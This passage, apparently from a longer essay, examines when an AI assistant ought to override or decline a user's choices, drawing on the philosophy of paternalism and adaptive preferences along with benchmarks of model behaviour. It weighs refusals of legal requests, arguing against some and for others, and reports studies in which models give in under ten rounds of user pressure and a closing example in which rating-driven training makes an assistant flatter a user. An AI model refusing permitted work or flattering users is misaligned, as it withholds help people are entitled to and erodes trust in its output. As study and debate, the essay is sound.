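This account is easier to accept than to apply. It relies on the user's own judgment, which addiction can affect, since an addict who dreads withdrawal may find the case for continuing unusually persuasive. Whether someone seeks help is also imperfect evidence, because people who want to quit may be too ashamed to ask or unable to pay. The idea of a spurious preference would also be dangerous for an assistant to use, because a user can't easily disprove the claim that she doesn't really want what she asks for. If a man who has always hated running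 wants a marathon plan because everyone in his office has one, he may be fooling himself, but he may also come to love it. An assistant should call a preference spurious only when the user has more or less said so herself, as the nurse would have if she had told it that she wants to stop and can't.

Doing what a user with a compulsion asks may not help him even for one night. Suppose a man asks his assistant thirty times between midnight and dawn whether the front door is locked. Each answer calms him for a few minutes. Therapists often advise relatives to cut back on this kind of reassurance because it tends to keep the compulsion going. An abrupt refusal at 3 a.m. might only frighten him, so the assistant would do better to wait until he is calm and suggest that they agree on a limit to how often it will answer, which he can discuss with his therapist.

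### Mill's principle

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving people alone in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. Other people may reason or plead with him, but if he is unmoved they must let him do as he likes. On this view, an assistant may tell the widower once that his losses are adding up.

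Mill knew that hardly anyone's choices affect only themselves. He gave the individual authority over the part of life in which "it is chiefly the individual that is interested." He thought others could hold a father who gambles away the rent responsible for failing his family, though not for gambling. The widower has no dependents and pays his bills, but if the nurse's $200 were her children's grocery money, the assistant would have a reason to decline other than protecting her from herself.

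In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about external preferences) finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One is the utilitarian argument that people who interfere for somebody's own good usually do more harm than good. Dworkin replies that this supports only a presumption against interfering, since there may be exceptions. The other argument is that free choice is valuable whatever its results. Dworkin thinks even this allows some paternalism, because a person can use one free choice to destroy many later ones. For example, Mill himself thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery.

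### Checking a choice and overriding it

Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A *soft paternalist* would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes override a choice that is voluntary and informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the difference with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody nearby can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back until someone finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might not.

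Soft paternalism is attractive because it protects people from choices that aren't fully theirs and respects the rest. It suits an assistant especially well, since an assistant can usually talk to the person before deciding whether to intervene. It can ask the accountant whether he has changed his mind since Monday, and he can answer in a few seconds.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as voluntary. Habit, tiredness and mood influence most choices, and a determined paternalist could use any of these to dismiss a choice he dislikes. He might argue that nobody in his right mind would spend $200 a month on blackjack, so the widower can't be in his right mind. The soft paternalist is then enforcing his own view of a good life and calling it a check on voluntariness. To avoid this, an assistant needs evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on how foolish the choice looks, such as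 the user's earlier instructions or a sudden change in how she writes.

The argument for hard paternalism is strongest when the loss is huge and permanent. Suppose the widower wants to bet his $400,000 house on one hand. He is sober, has thought about it for weeks, and understands that if he loses he will probably have to move into a rented room. A hard paternalist can say that a few seconds of excitement can't be worth years of poverty, and that losing the house would leave him with far fewer choices. She can also say that reasonable people would agree in advance to some limits on their choices. Many of us know that we give too little weight to the future, and might accept a rule requiring seat belts for that reason.

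Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, lists the standard objections to it. One is that people are generally the best judges of their own interests. The widower, for example, is the best judge of what his evenings are worth. Another is that people learn to choose well by making choices, including bad ones. A third is the slippery slope, since a rule written for houses can easily spread to the monthly $200 and then to a second dessert.

 

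Some philosophers reject hard paternalism entirely. David Birks sets out an Anti-Paternalism Principle, under which nobody may act paternalistically against a person's will when that person's decision is competent and informed, however much good it would do. If refusing to help counts as paternalism, an assistant that followed this principle could never refuse, for the widower's own sake, to help with his bet.

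### Is it paternalism to say no?

Whether an assistant is being paternalistic when it declines to place the widower's bet depends on the definition. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a paternalistic act or omission must interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, occur without that person's consent, and be intended only to benefit them. A plain refusal may not meet the first condition, because the widower can still place the bet himself on the casino's website.

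Other definitions of paternalism depend on the reason for the refusal. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert because he thinks his guests are getting a little overweight. The host has been quite paternalistic, even though the guests had no right to dessert and can buy some on the way home. He would not have been if he had skipped it to save money. Cornell also quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who says paternalism can work "through action or through omission" when one person substitutes her judgment for another's about something that is the other person's to decide.

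Cornell objects to paternalism because it insults people by implying that they can't make good judgments for themselves. He argues that force matters less than people suppose. In one of his examples, two smokers who have often failed to quit plan a fishing trip in northern Canada. One secretly removes all the cigarettes and tells the other only after takeoff. In a second version, the friend insists that quitting is the smoker's own choice but tapes pictures of the smoker's children to his cigarette packs, emails him photographs of diseased organs and charges him triple at the pharmacy. Cornell finds the second friend's behavior worse, although it leaves the smoker freer.

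The comparison suggests that an assistant should decline openly, if it declines at all. Saying "I'd rather not place this bet" insults the widower less than months of hints, slow replies and gambling sites that disappear from his search results without explanation. But the friend on the fishing trip gives up cigarettes too, and Cornell adds that the trip would look quite different if he didn't smoke. No assistant can share a user's hardship in that way.

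Fox (2019) argues in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* that a paternalist must act out of care for the person, and that this care softens the insult and partly excuses a paternalist who gets it wrong. He describes Malcolm, who visits all the local shops each morning and buys every carton of his brother's favorite cigarettes because his brother is trying to quit. Fox's excuse doesn't apply to a company that makes its assistant refuse bets because it fears lawsuits. The refusal may be reasonable, but the company should not present it to the widower as concern for him.

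It seems best to accept that a refusal for the user's own good is usually paternalistic, and then ask how much he loses by it. If the widower has a phone and a working browser, he can place the bet himself and loses about two minutes. Refusing to bet the house is therefore fairly easy to justify, even for someone who would never support a law against the bet. The small loss doesn't justify refusing to bet the $200, because he has decided what to do with a sum he can afford and the assistant has no better information.

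Refusals are harder to justify when the user depends on the assistant. Suppose a man who is paralyzed from the neck down uses one to shop, bank and control his television. If it won't order whiskey, he may have to wait for a visitor and explain himself, which his neighbors don't have to do. For him, a refusal works much like a ban, so it should require nearly as strong a justification as a caregiver would need to lock the liquor cabinet.

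If every major assistant refuses the same request, users can't get help by switching between them. Similarly, Malcolm's brother can go elsewhere for cigarettes if Malcolm buys all of them in one shop, but not if he empties every shop. A company deciding whether to refuse a legal request should consider what its competitors refuse, as well as what its own users could do without its help.

### "Don't let me"

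On Monday, the accountant told his assistant, "Don't let me gamble, whatever I say." This is *precommitment*, an attempt to control one's later actions. Odysseus did it when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. His crew couldn't hear him beg because they had wax in their ears, but the assistant will hear everything the accountant says on Friday.

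He consented to the refusal on Monday but has now withdrawn his consent, so the assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. The reason to follow Monday's is that he gave it for this very situation, in which he expected to judge badly. If the assistant drops the rule as soon as he asks, the rule can't protect him. But people change their minds, and a decision made on a Monday shouldn't bind him for life. He might have since concluded that an occasional game with friends would do him no harm.

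The assistant can prepare for this by asking him on Monday what conditions a later transfer should meet. He might choose a 24-hour wait, a weekly limit or a conversation with his sister. A wait is useful because an urge often fades overnight, while a real change of mind is likely to last. If he chose the wait, the assistant can remind him of it on Friday and offer to make the transfer on Saturday night if he still wants it.

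Delay can help in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to save part of a future raise. People hate losing money they already have, so they find it easier to give up part of a raise that hasn't arrived.

The accountant's instruction allows the assistant to refuse the transfer, but not to lock his bank account or lie about his balance. The assistant should also tell him on Monday that its promise offers only weak protection, because he can still gamble without its help. It could help him block betting payments through his bank or join a self-exclusion scheme, under which gambling companies agree to turn him away.

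An assistant should not always follow a user's earlier instruction over a later one. Suppose a woman with an eating disorder says on Monday, "Don't let me order dinner this week." On Friday she is hungry and asks for pasta. Her illness probably led her to set the rule, and asking for pasta may be the healthier of the two requests. The assistant should order the food, and it should have declined the rule on Monday.

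### Ten rounds of pushback

A well-chosen rule doesn't help if the accountant can talk the assistant out of it. Kelley and Riedl tested how models respond to such pressure. They had GPT-4o write 250 scenarios, each about a person with a long-term goal and an immediate preference that works against it. One copy of an open model, Qwen3 235B, played an adviser who knew what the goal would require. Another copy played the user and argued for the immediate preference for ten rounds. After each round, GPT-4o mini judged whether the adviser had given up on the goal to accommodate the preference.

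The conversations came in three versions. In the first, the adviser knew nothing about the user's background. In the second, it received a short description of the user, including age, education and personality. In the third, the user also argued from invented personal experiences. The odds that an adviser gave in rose by roughly 40% with each round. The description alone made no significant difference, but the personal arguments multiplied the odds by about 4.6, though this effect may vary between rounds. With that increase, if 10% of advisers would have given in without the personal arguments, about 34% would have given in with them.

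So the accountant's stored profile may be less of a problem than what he says about his terrible week. The evidence is limited because one model played both user and adviser, and the adviser's instructions explained why pleasing the user would be tempting. The scenarios also specify in advance which of the user's wishes is genuine. A real person who argues for ten rounds that she no longer wants to run a marathon may be right, and an adviser that accepts this hasn't necessarily failed her.

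### Do models notice who is at risk?

An assistant has to notice a danger before it can weigh a user's safety against her wishes. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this on ten models. A user mentioned a serious constraint, such as a severe allergy, along with some trivial facts. After a few unrelated questions, the user asked eagerly about an activity that would be dangerous for someone with that constraint. The test had five scenarios with 337 cases each. A model passed if it acknowledged the constraint and took it into account, even if it didn't advise against the activity.

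Models passed 75.1% of the time on average when the user was the only person involved. When three other people were keen on the activity, the rate fell to 43.2%. Adding three people with unrelated tastes lowered the rate much less, so the models were apparently giving too much weight to other people's enthusiasm rather than just losing track of the conversation.

Alberts and colleagues also tried simple remedies on six of the models, using a scenario with two enthusiastic companions. Telling the models to be "helpful and harmless" produced a pass rate of only 51.5%. Telling them to consider the user's personal risks and constraints raised it to 94.6%. The models could evidently use this information but often didn't unless prompted to. Llama 3.1 405B judged the responses and also got the best score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than these large differences.

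Later tests used many more cases and newer models. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, with and without background about the user. Including this background raised safety scores by 43.2% across six models. They also built a system that selects which facts to ask for. It improved scores by up to 31.6% and asked an average of 2.7 questions.

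*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that telling an AI about the user solves only part of the problem. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the judge rated the advice about 5. When it learned that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation together, it rated the same advice about 3. Including up to five facts about the user in the question raised the score for new answers to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without information about the user.

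Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The judge rated the same kind of advice as safe or very safe for less vulnerable users, so an assistant that treated everyone as vulnerable would restrict many people for no benefit.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model detects a risk, and a model could do well on them and still nag the widower every month. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety system that also chooses a response. It builds a profile of the user, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and either allows it, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or simply refuses. These four options are better than only allowing or refusing, but a risk score can't by itself show whether the user has accepted the risk. An experienced climber and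 a man in despair might ask about the same icy ridge, and the assistant should answer them very differently.

### Children and people in crisis

Mill limited his principle to adults capable of running their own lives. Anyone who wants to interfere with such an adult has to justify it, but when the person is a child, the burden falls on whoever objects to the interference. Children are still learning to judge risks and can do lasting damage to options they will want later. If the user asking for the casino transfer is 14, the assistant should decline, even if he has set a budget and argues thoughtfully for the value of his evenings.

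Age alone shouldn't determine what an assistant declines. A 16-year-old who asks a frank question about contraception or alcohol is often safer with an accurate answer than without one, and she needs practice at making decisions. Her age may also be unclear, in which case the assistant can give information that would protect a user of any age and be more careful about actions, such as buying something or arranging to meet a stranger.

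Older people need a different approach, because they keep an adult's right to make their own decisions. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 types of risk that chatbots can pose to them, and notes that research on older users has focused more on usefulness than on safety. Such a list can help an assistant recognize a scam aimed at a retired teacher, but questioning how she spends her money because of her age alone would be insulting.

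A crisis can justify intervening in the choices of an adult who would normally decide for herself. Most people know that severe depression can distort their judgment, and might well agree in advance that others should protect them for a while if they became severely depressed. Fox thinks we should lock away a friend's brandy and firearms when he is feeling particularly low. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) discusses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who opposed most paternalism but allowed temporary intervention of this kind, so even a strict soft paternalist can support it.

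When a user seems to be thinking about suicide, an assistant should not provide anything that would help her harm herself, even if she sounds calm and says she has thought it through. The assistant can't examine her, and a mistake could be irreversible. But a bare refusal would leave her alone, so the assistant should keep talking to her, ask directly whether she is safe, and help her reach a crisis line or somebody she trusts. If she is in immediate danger, it should urge her to call emergency services.

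If a terminally ill man asks how his state's assisted-dying law works, the assistant can explain the process, because doctors will assess him under that law and he needs to understand it. The assistant can also ask how he is coping and whether anyone has talked to him about pain relief.

Extra caution should end when the crisis does. If the woman asks the following spring for help planning a solo hiking trip, the assistant can remember what happened without treating the trip as a symptom. It might ask whether anyone will know her route, as it would ask any hiker.

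## Preferences shaped by poor options

The hotel cleaner who wants a polite note accepting a job without paid vacation has read the contract and isn't in a crisis. She may have stopped wanting paid vacation because nobody ever offered it to her. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms or lowers because their options are few or bad. They agree that some adaptive preferences are poor evidence of what people need, but disagree about which ones. An assistant has to take some position on this, because many of its users will ask for very little.

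### The fox and the grapes

In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) questions utilitarianism using his main example, the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his opinion of the grapes is a bad reason for keeping them from him.

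The fox in the fable falsely believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. In his preface to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton points out that a purer case would be a fox who stops wanting grapes. This fox makes no mistake about the grapes, and his new desire is fully satisfied. Elster still thought the fox would have been better off with the grapes. He added that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy everyone, so a utilitarian would have no guidance.

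Elster didn't object to every change of this kind. A Buddhist or a Stoic may set out to want only what she can have, which Elster called *character planning*. She does this deliberately and for a reason, whereas the fox's wants change through a process he neither controls nor notices. Elster also distinguished adaptive preferences from those that change because people learn something. Learned preferences tend to last, while adaptive ones often reverse, as with someone who prefers whichever of the city or the country he is living in.

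In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum quotes a test that Elster proposed. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped that wish. A preference can fail this test without having been shaped by necessity, because a person may sincerely like the only option available.

### The widows who said they were well

Amartya Sen was more interested in people who had never tried to get what they lacked. Nussbaum reports his best-known evidence, a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent." Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be worse fed and in worse health. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) gives the widowers' figure as 48.5%, but the gap is large either way. If a clinic had surveyed equal numbers of each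 and allocated 100 appointments in proportion to complaints, widowers would have received about 95.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, explains the same distortion of desires by distinguishing wanting something from valuing it. A poor woman may value good health as much as anyone and still not let herself want it, because she expects to be disappointed. Sen wrote that people in her position "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people want with confidence. So comparing how strongly two people want something partly measures how much hope each has.

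Sen accepted that desires are evidence of what a person values, and he thought this could be a reason to support them. He objected to using the strength of a desire to measure how well someone is doing, especially when comparing her with someone better off. If the cleaner says she wants a job near her daughter's school, that is good evidence about the job she wants, but her silence about vacation is much weaker evidence that she doesn't need any.

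Nussbaum thought Elster condemned too many preferences. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. People often lower such hopes without deciding to, because they can't achieve them, and are usually better off. She argued that we need a view about what people are entitled to in order to explain why a serf's acceptance of feudalism is different.

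Nussbaum's own proposal is a list of *central capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as being well nourished, being safe from assault and planning one's own life. Because these are opportunities, a person with enough to eat may still choose to fast. But if someone has become used to lacking one of them, Nussbaum doesn't treat their contentment as a reason to leave them without it.

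One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. Women there got less pay than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong. Nussbaum says that women in Jayamma's position have to see first that their situation is bad, and then that they have a right to a better one.

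### Three people and four tests

A woman works mornings in a bakery, and her wages go into her husband's account. He gives her $120 a week for food, the children's clothes and anything she needs herself, and spends the rest of both incomes as he likes. She says he has always been better with money, and she asks her AI assistant to help her make the $120 last.

A man has used a wheelchair since a car crash when he was 19. For a year or two he wanted little except to walk again. Now 45, he says he likes his life and wouldn't change his body if he could. He wants help planning a new kitchen. The third user is a sprinter whose knee ended her career at 31. She wants a beginner's course in chess and says she is glad to be done with running.

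Elster's test judges a preference by how it formed. The woman in the bakery never decided to give up a say over money. She grew up in a house run the same way, so her preference is suspect. But if she had argued about it for years and then deliberately trained herself to stop caring, her preference would pass, though the allowance would be just as unfair. The other two might fail. The man's wish to walk faded without his noticing, and the sprinter may have lost interest in running because she can't run. Since the test could pass the woman and fail the other two, it is not much use for deciding who needs more than they ask for.

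Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poor countries, proposed a test with three conditions, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes in full. A preference is adaptive in her sense only if all of these hold:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which means, roughly, a minimally good human life.
2. The person formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
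3. We believe she might change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

The woman probably meets all three conditions, at least if she skips meals or dental care to stay within the $120. She might well think differently after a year with her own bank account. The man and the sprinter don't meet the first condition, because nothing about his life or her chess prevents them from flourishing. Khader deliberately avoids calling preferences like the woman's irrational. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because she doesn't want to portray the women who have them as mere victims.

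The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the ones worth acting on are those the person would endorse on reflection. The man's and the sprinter's preferences easily meet this test. The woman's preference also meets it if she thinks it over and still believes a good wife leaves money to her husband, but not if she says she wishes she didn't have to settle for this.

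| Test | Woman on the allowance | Man in the wheelchair | Sprinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the wish adapt without her or him noticing? | Suspect, unless she chose to want less | Suspect, if the wish to walk just faded | Suspect, if she just lost interest |
| Nussbaum: does it accept the loss of a central capability? | Suspect | Disputed | Fine |
| Khader: is it bad for basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and likely to change in better ones? | Probably suspect | Fine | Fine |
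| Bruckner: would the person endorse it on reflection? | Depends on her answer | Fine | Fine |

Khader's test gives the most sensible results here, but somebody has to judge what counts as flourishing. Bruckner's is the easiest for an assistant to use, because the assistant can ask her. But the woman may have lowered her standards along with her wishes, so her standards may not reveal that her wishes are too low. Asking her to reflect harder helps only up to a point, and nobody could meet the demand of full-information accounts that she first know what every alternative is like.

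### If every preference adapts

Begon accepts that all our preferences are adaptive in one sense, because we form them with some idea of what is possible. People who grow up by the sea, for example, learn to like fish. Some philosophers therefore think the debate is misdirected. They argue that the fact that a preference adapted can't be what is wrong with it.

The sprinter's case supports this view, since her tastes changed to fit her knee and nobody is worse off. So does a variation on the case of the woman in the bakery. Suppose she grew up rich, with her own money, and adopted the idea of an allowance after reading about it in a magazine. Her preference would not be a response to poor options, but the $120 would still leave her short of food.

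A preference's history does matter in other cases. Begon compares a person who enters a religious order with a woman in a male-dominated society who has never had any comforts. Both say they are content with very little, but the first had other options and knew about them. We take that person's contentment as better evidence that a life without comforts can be good, because he has some idea what he gave up. The woman's contentment is weaker evidence because she never had the alternative, not because she adapted to having little.

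### "I like my life"

The man in the wheelchair is the hardest case for Nussbaum. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, argued that the capability approach treats disabled people as lacking something central, such as bodily health. If so, anyone who says he is happy with a disabled life seems to prefer something worse, and supporters of the approach can dismiss what he says as a coping mechanism. Begon, who sets out this criticism, adds that Nussbaum's method may be circular. People with reliable preferences help decide what goes on her list of central capabilities, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favors what is on the list.

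The criticism matters outside philosophy because people often refuse to believe what disabled people say about their own lives. *Disability and Social Epistemology* (Reynolds and Timpe) describes a regular failure to accept such testimony and connects it to the intuition that disability is horrible. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (Begon 2018) calls widespread mistrust of underrepresented groups a serious injustice. A doctor who assumes that a patient's life must be miserable may offer him less treatment or press him to accept treatment he doesn't want.

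Barnes instead separates a person's features from what others have done to her. We don't dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay, even where prejudice makes his life harder, and Barnes thinks we should treat contentment with a disability the same way. On her view, a preference becomes suspect when it comes from a social wrong, as when a battered wife wants to stay with her husband. Carter's summary in *Minority Minds* is that, for Barnes, a physical disability makes a body merely different from the norm. It may still frustrate particular plans, so becoming disabled can be a real loss for one person and a gain for another.

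Begon doubts that the line between the person and the society is so clear. Deafness shuts people out mainly because hearing people design schools and workplaces for themselves, whereas severe chronic pain would be disabling in any society. She would instead ask whether the person had the central capabilities when he formed the preference. Her test doesn't also require him to value them, which removes the circularity. With a wheelchair and a building he can get into, the man has the capability to move around, so his view counts fully.

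Begon's test would still exclude some people who know their own lives very well. If a woman has been in pain since birth and says that she flourishes, her view would not count when we decide whether freedom from severe pain belongs on the list. Begon insists that excluding her view doesn't imply that she is irrational, but the woman may not find that comforting.

An assistant can plan a kitchen without settling this dispute. It should believe the man about his own life and suggest lower counters and a sink he can roll under. It should not bring up spinal-injury trials he didn't ask about. Believing him doesn't commit it to the claim that paralysis leaves nobody worse off, so it can answer a grieving, newly injured user without telling her she has lost nothing.

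A disabled man's contentment with his body is different from his putting up with steps that keep him out of a building. Suppose he tells the assistant to skip a restaurant because he can't get in and "it's not worth making a fuss." The assistant should find him another restaurant for tonight. It can also mention that US law requires many businesses to remove such barriers when they can do so easily, and offer to write to the owner. Barnes's account supports this too, since the obstacle is something other people built.

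### How outsiders misread a choice

Khader warns that outsiders often see an adaptive preference where there isn't one. The review describes three such mistakes. Outsiders may take a choice for a deep preference when the person is only making the best of bad options, overlook a trade-off that somebody has forced on her, or mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

One of Khader's examples is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. She has judged that if she refuses him, she could lose his income and her physical safety. An aid worker might wrongly conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself. She wouldn't learn anything she needs from a talk about self-respect, but a job or a safe place to live might change what she does.

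Khader also holds that a choice can be rational even when an adaptive preference lies behind it, and that outsiders should then change only the person's conditions. The reviewer asks why we should call such a preference adaptive if nothing is wrong with it and the person has made a choice under bad conditions. The question is fair, and it applies to much of what the woman in the bakery asks for. Wanting to stretch $120 is sensible when that is all she has, but her belief that she shouldn't have more may be adaptive.

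But outsiders are sometimes right. Nussbaum visited a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterward they protested to local officials for clean water and electricity. When she asked what had changed most, they answered almost together, "We are cleaner now," and they didn't want to go back to how they had lived before.

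This is the sort of evidence Khader's third condition calls for, and it comes from the women themselves. It has limits, because people who have just finished a program may say what its organizers hope to hear, and the program might have changed their tastes as well as revealed them. But the women went on to demand things the program hadn't given them, which is hard to explain as politeness. An outsider who believes people want too little should be able to say what those people would probably think after trying something better, and should take it seriously if they try the alternative and prefer what they had.

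### What she is owed and what she asked for

Begon's most useful distinction is between preferences as evidence of what would be best for a person in her actual circumstances and preferences as evidence of what justice entitles her to. A preference can be a good guide to one and a bad guide to the other.

She returns to Sen's widows. Some of them may have gone hungry so that their children could eat, out of love or because the children would look after them later. Given how little food there was, this could be the right choice, and nobody should call it irrational. But it would be absurd for an official to infer that widows need less food than widowers. The fox is the reverse case. He would be happier if he wanted the grapes and got them, but nobody owes him any.

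Most of the literature on adaptive preferences is about officials and constitutions. Sen, Nussbaum and Begon all want to stop governments from treating quiet acceptance as proof that people have enough. None of this implies that anyone should refuse the widow when she asks for help feeding her children, since a refusal would only take away another option when she already has too few.

The distinction is most useful when an assistant works for someone who allocates resources. Suppose a city employee asks it to rank neighborhoods for street repairs by number of complaints. The ranking will favor neighborhoods where people expect the city to respond. The assistant should produce the list, point out this problem, and offer a second ranking based on road inspections.

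### Making $120 last

The assistant should start by helping the woman in the bakery make a good budget. If it declined because the allowance is unfair, she would still have $120 but no plan for spending it.

A careful budget may also reveal a shortfall. If the food and clothes her family needs cost $190 a week, the assistant can show her that she is $70 short, a gap she may have been covering by skipping lunch. That takes her through the first of Nussbaum's two stages without a lecture on marriage. The assistant can then mention that many couples set the household budget together from both incomes, and that she can ask the bakery to pay her wages into her own account. It can offer to help with either, and drop the subject if she isn't interested.

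This fits the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to hold an assistant to the standards of its role. A good adviser at a credit union would help with the $120 and also ask where the wages go.

A serious argument against saying anything is that if the assistant makes the woman resent her allowance but leaves her no way to change it, it may only make her unhappy. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage by the Indian writer Rabindranath Tagore, whose narrator says that if a woman can't change the rules of her life, it may hurt less not to notice the injustice. Nussbaum would still call it progress for the woman to learn that she has a right to better treatment. But an assistant has less reason to be confident of that, because it won't face the consequences at home. It should therefore suggest something she can do, such as opening the account, rather than simply tell her that she is badly off.

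The suggestion could also be dangerous. The review of Khader's book mentions women who face more violence at home when they start to earn more. If the husband reads his wife's phone, a chat about a separate account could start a fight or worse. Before the assistant raises the subject, it should ask whether anyone else can see their conversations. It should not open an account without being asked or put a reminder on the family calendar. If she says she is afraid of him, it can tell her that domestic violence services also help with money, and ask how she could contact one safely.

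The cleaner's case is easier. When the assistant mentions that other applicants sometimes ask for paid vacation, it should be honest about the risk of asking and let her weigh it, since she knows better than it does how badly she needs the job. It should also check where she lives. In the United States, no federal law requires paid vacation, so she would usually be asking for a favor. In the European Union, workers have a right to at least four weeks of paid leave, and the assistant should tell her so before it writes a note giving that up.

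The sprinter needs a chess course. The assistant has no reason to ask how she really feels about running.

### When a suggestion isn't enough

Some philosophers think that adaptive preferences can justify more than suggestions. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) discusses David Enoch's criterion for when choices based on such preferences are less than fully autonomous. Enoch thinks these choices lose some of their usual protection against interference. That removes one objection to stepping in, but it doesn't show that stepping in would help. It usually wouldn't help the woman in the bakery, because an assistant that overruled her about money would be treating her much as her husband does.

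The case for doing more is stronger when someone else profits from her low expectations. Suppose her husband asks his own assistant to draft an agreement in which she permanently signs over her wages, and he says she is fine with it. The prude discussed earlier could waive a protection because he knew what he wanted and could refuse the deal. The woman may not know what she wants or be able to refuse, so her reported consent should not settle the matter. His assistant should decline to draft the agreement unless she has independent advice.

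A similar problem arises when an employer asks an assistant to search applicants' messages for signs of who has learned to accept the least. The assistant should decline, because the employer would be using applicants' past deprivation to set their wages. He may still bargain over pay, and the assistant can help him write an offer.

The woman herself might ask for something she can't undo, such as putting her half of the house in her husband's name. The assistant should then explain what she would lose, suggest a lawyer who doesn't also work for him, and hold off on filing until she has had a chance to see one, rather than just add a remark to the finished form. Her low expectations make her agreement weaker evidence that the transfer is a good idea, though they don't prove it's a mistake. Waiting a few days would also do little harm compared with losing half a house.

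Children are another exception. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita describes a boy in northeastern Brazil who has to work and can't attend school. He and his parents may well rank more income above more schooling. A planner who satisfied that preference would find him more work. De Vita says we should instead ask what would have to change for school to become important to the family.

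If the boy's mother asks an assistant to find him more hours of work, it should not help take him further out of school. It should look for other sources of income, such as Brazil's Bolsa Família program, which pays poor families who meet conditions that include school attendance. It can also look for evening work for an adult in the house. The family needs the income, so declining without offering an alternative would do the boy little good.

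### Learning from people who ask for less

An assistant that learns from past choices can predict that a user with low expectations will ask for little again, and then advise the user to do so. Suppose two equally good cleaners use it each time they change jobs. One last asked for $18 an hour and the other for $22, and the assistant suggests that each ask for 5% more than last time. By the fourth job change, it suggests about $21.88 to one and $26.74 to the other. The gap has grown from $4.00 to $4.86 an hour, and the larger gap amounts to roughly $10,000 a year for full-time work. Both cleaners got the same percentage increase, and both may be pleased with the advice.

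Training on satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem. If the cleaner gives top marks to a note that accepts no vacation, she can't give a higher score to one that gets her two weeks. This applies Elster's point about wants that adapt without limit to a reward function. Developers who pool feedback from similar users may worsen the problem, because the cleaner would then inherit other cleaners' low expectations. Gabriel argues more generally that people's existing choices can't by themselves show what an AI ought to do, since people could be mistaken.

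Recent evidence shows that part of this mechanism exists. In 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 left out many more of the useful options when it had a profile of the person seeking advice, though we can't tell from this result whether people who expect little lose the most. Kelley and Riedl's 2026 study gives some reason for hope, because profiles made models less likely to accept a user's framing of a personal problem. An assistant that knew the cleaner's history might therefore be more likely to question whether she has to accept the contract as it stands.

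Developers could test for this problem by giving a model pairs of invented users who have the same skills, city and needs, but where one has a history of modest requests and the other a history of ambitious ones. They could then compare the salaries, medical referrals and legal remedies that the model mentions to each. If the user with modest requests hears about fewer of these options, the model is treating her past requests as a measure of what she can have.

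A partial remedy is to use a person's history for some things and not for others. Past orders are a good guide to how she takes her coffee. For pay, leave, medical care and legal rights, the assistant should start from what people in her position can usually get and adjust for what she says she wants now. If the usual level is itself low, as it would be if most hotel cleaners in her city went without paid vacation, the assistant should also look at what the better employers offer and tell her which of them are hiring.

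## Preferences the assistant has helped to create

A bus driver asks her assistant for a news briefing with a range of views every morning. She gives higher ratings to briefings that suggest she was right about something, so the assistant writes more of them. After two months, ordinary briefings irritate her. She now prefers the flattering kind, and would sincerely say so if asked.

The hotel cleaner learned to expect little from employers before she used an assistant, but the bus driver's new taste came from the assistant. Her satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that it has served her well, just as smokers' cravings are poor evidence that a cigarette company has served them well. But an assistant can't disregard every preference it has influenced, because some of that influence is good. A good recipe can give someone a taste for cardamom, and a good explanation can lead a bored student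 to become an astronomer.

### Wants that depend on what the AI does

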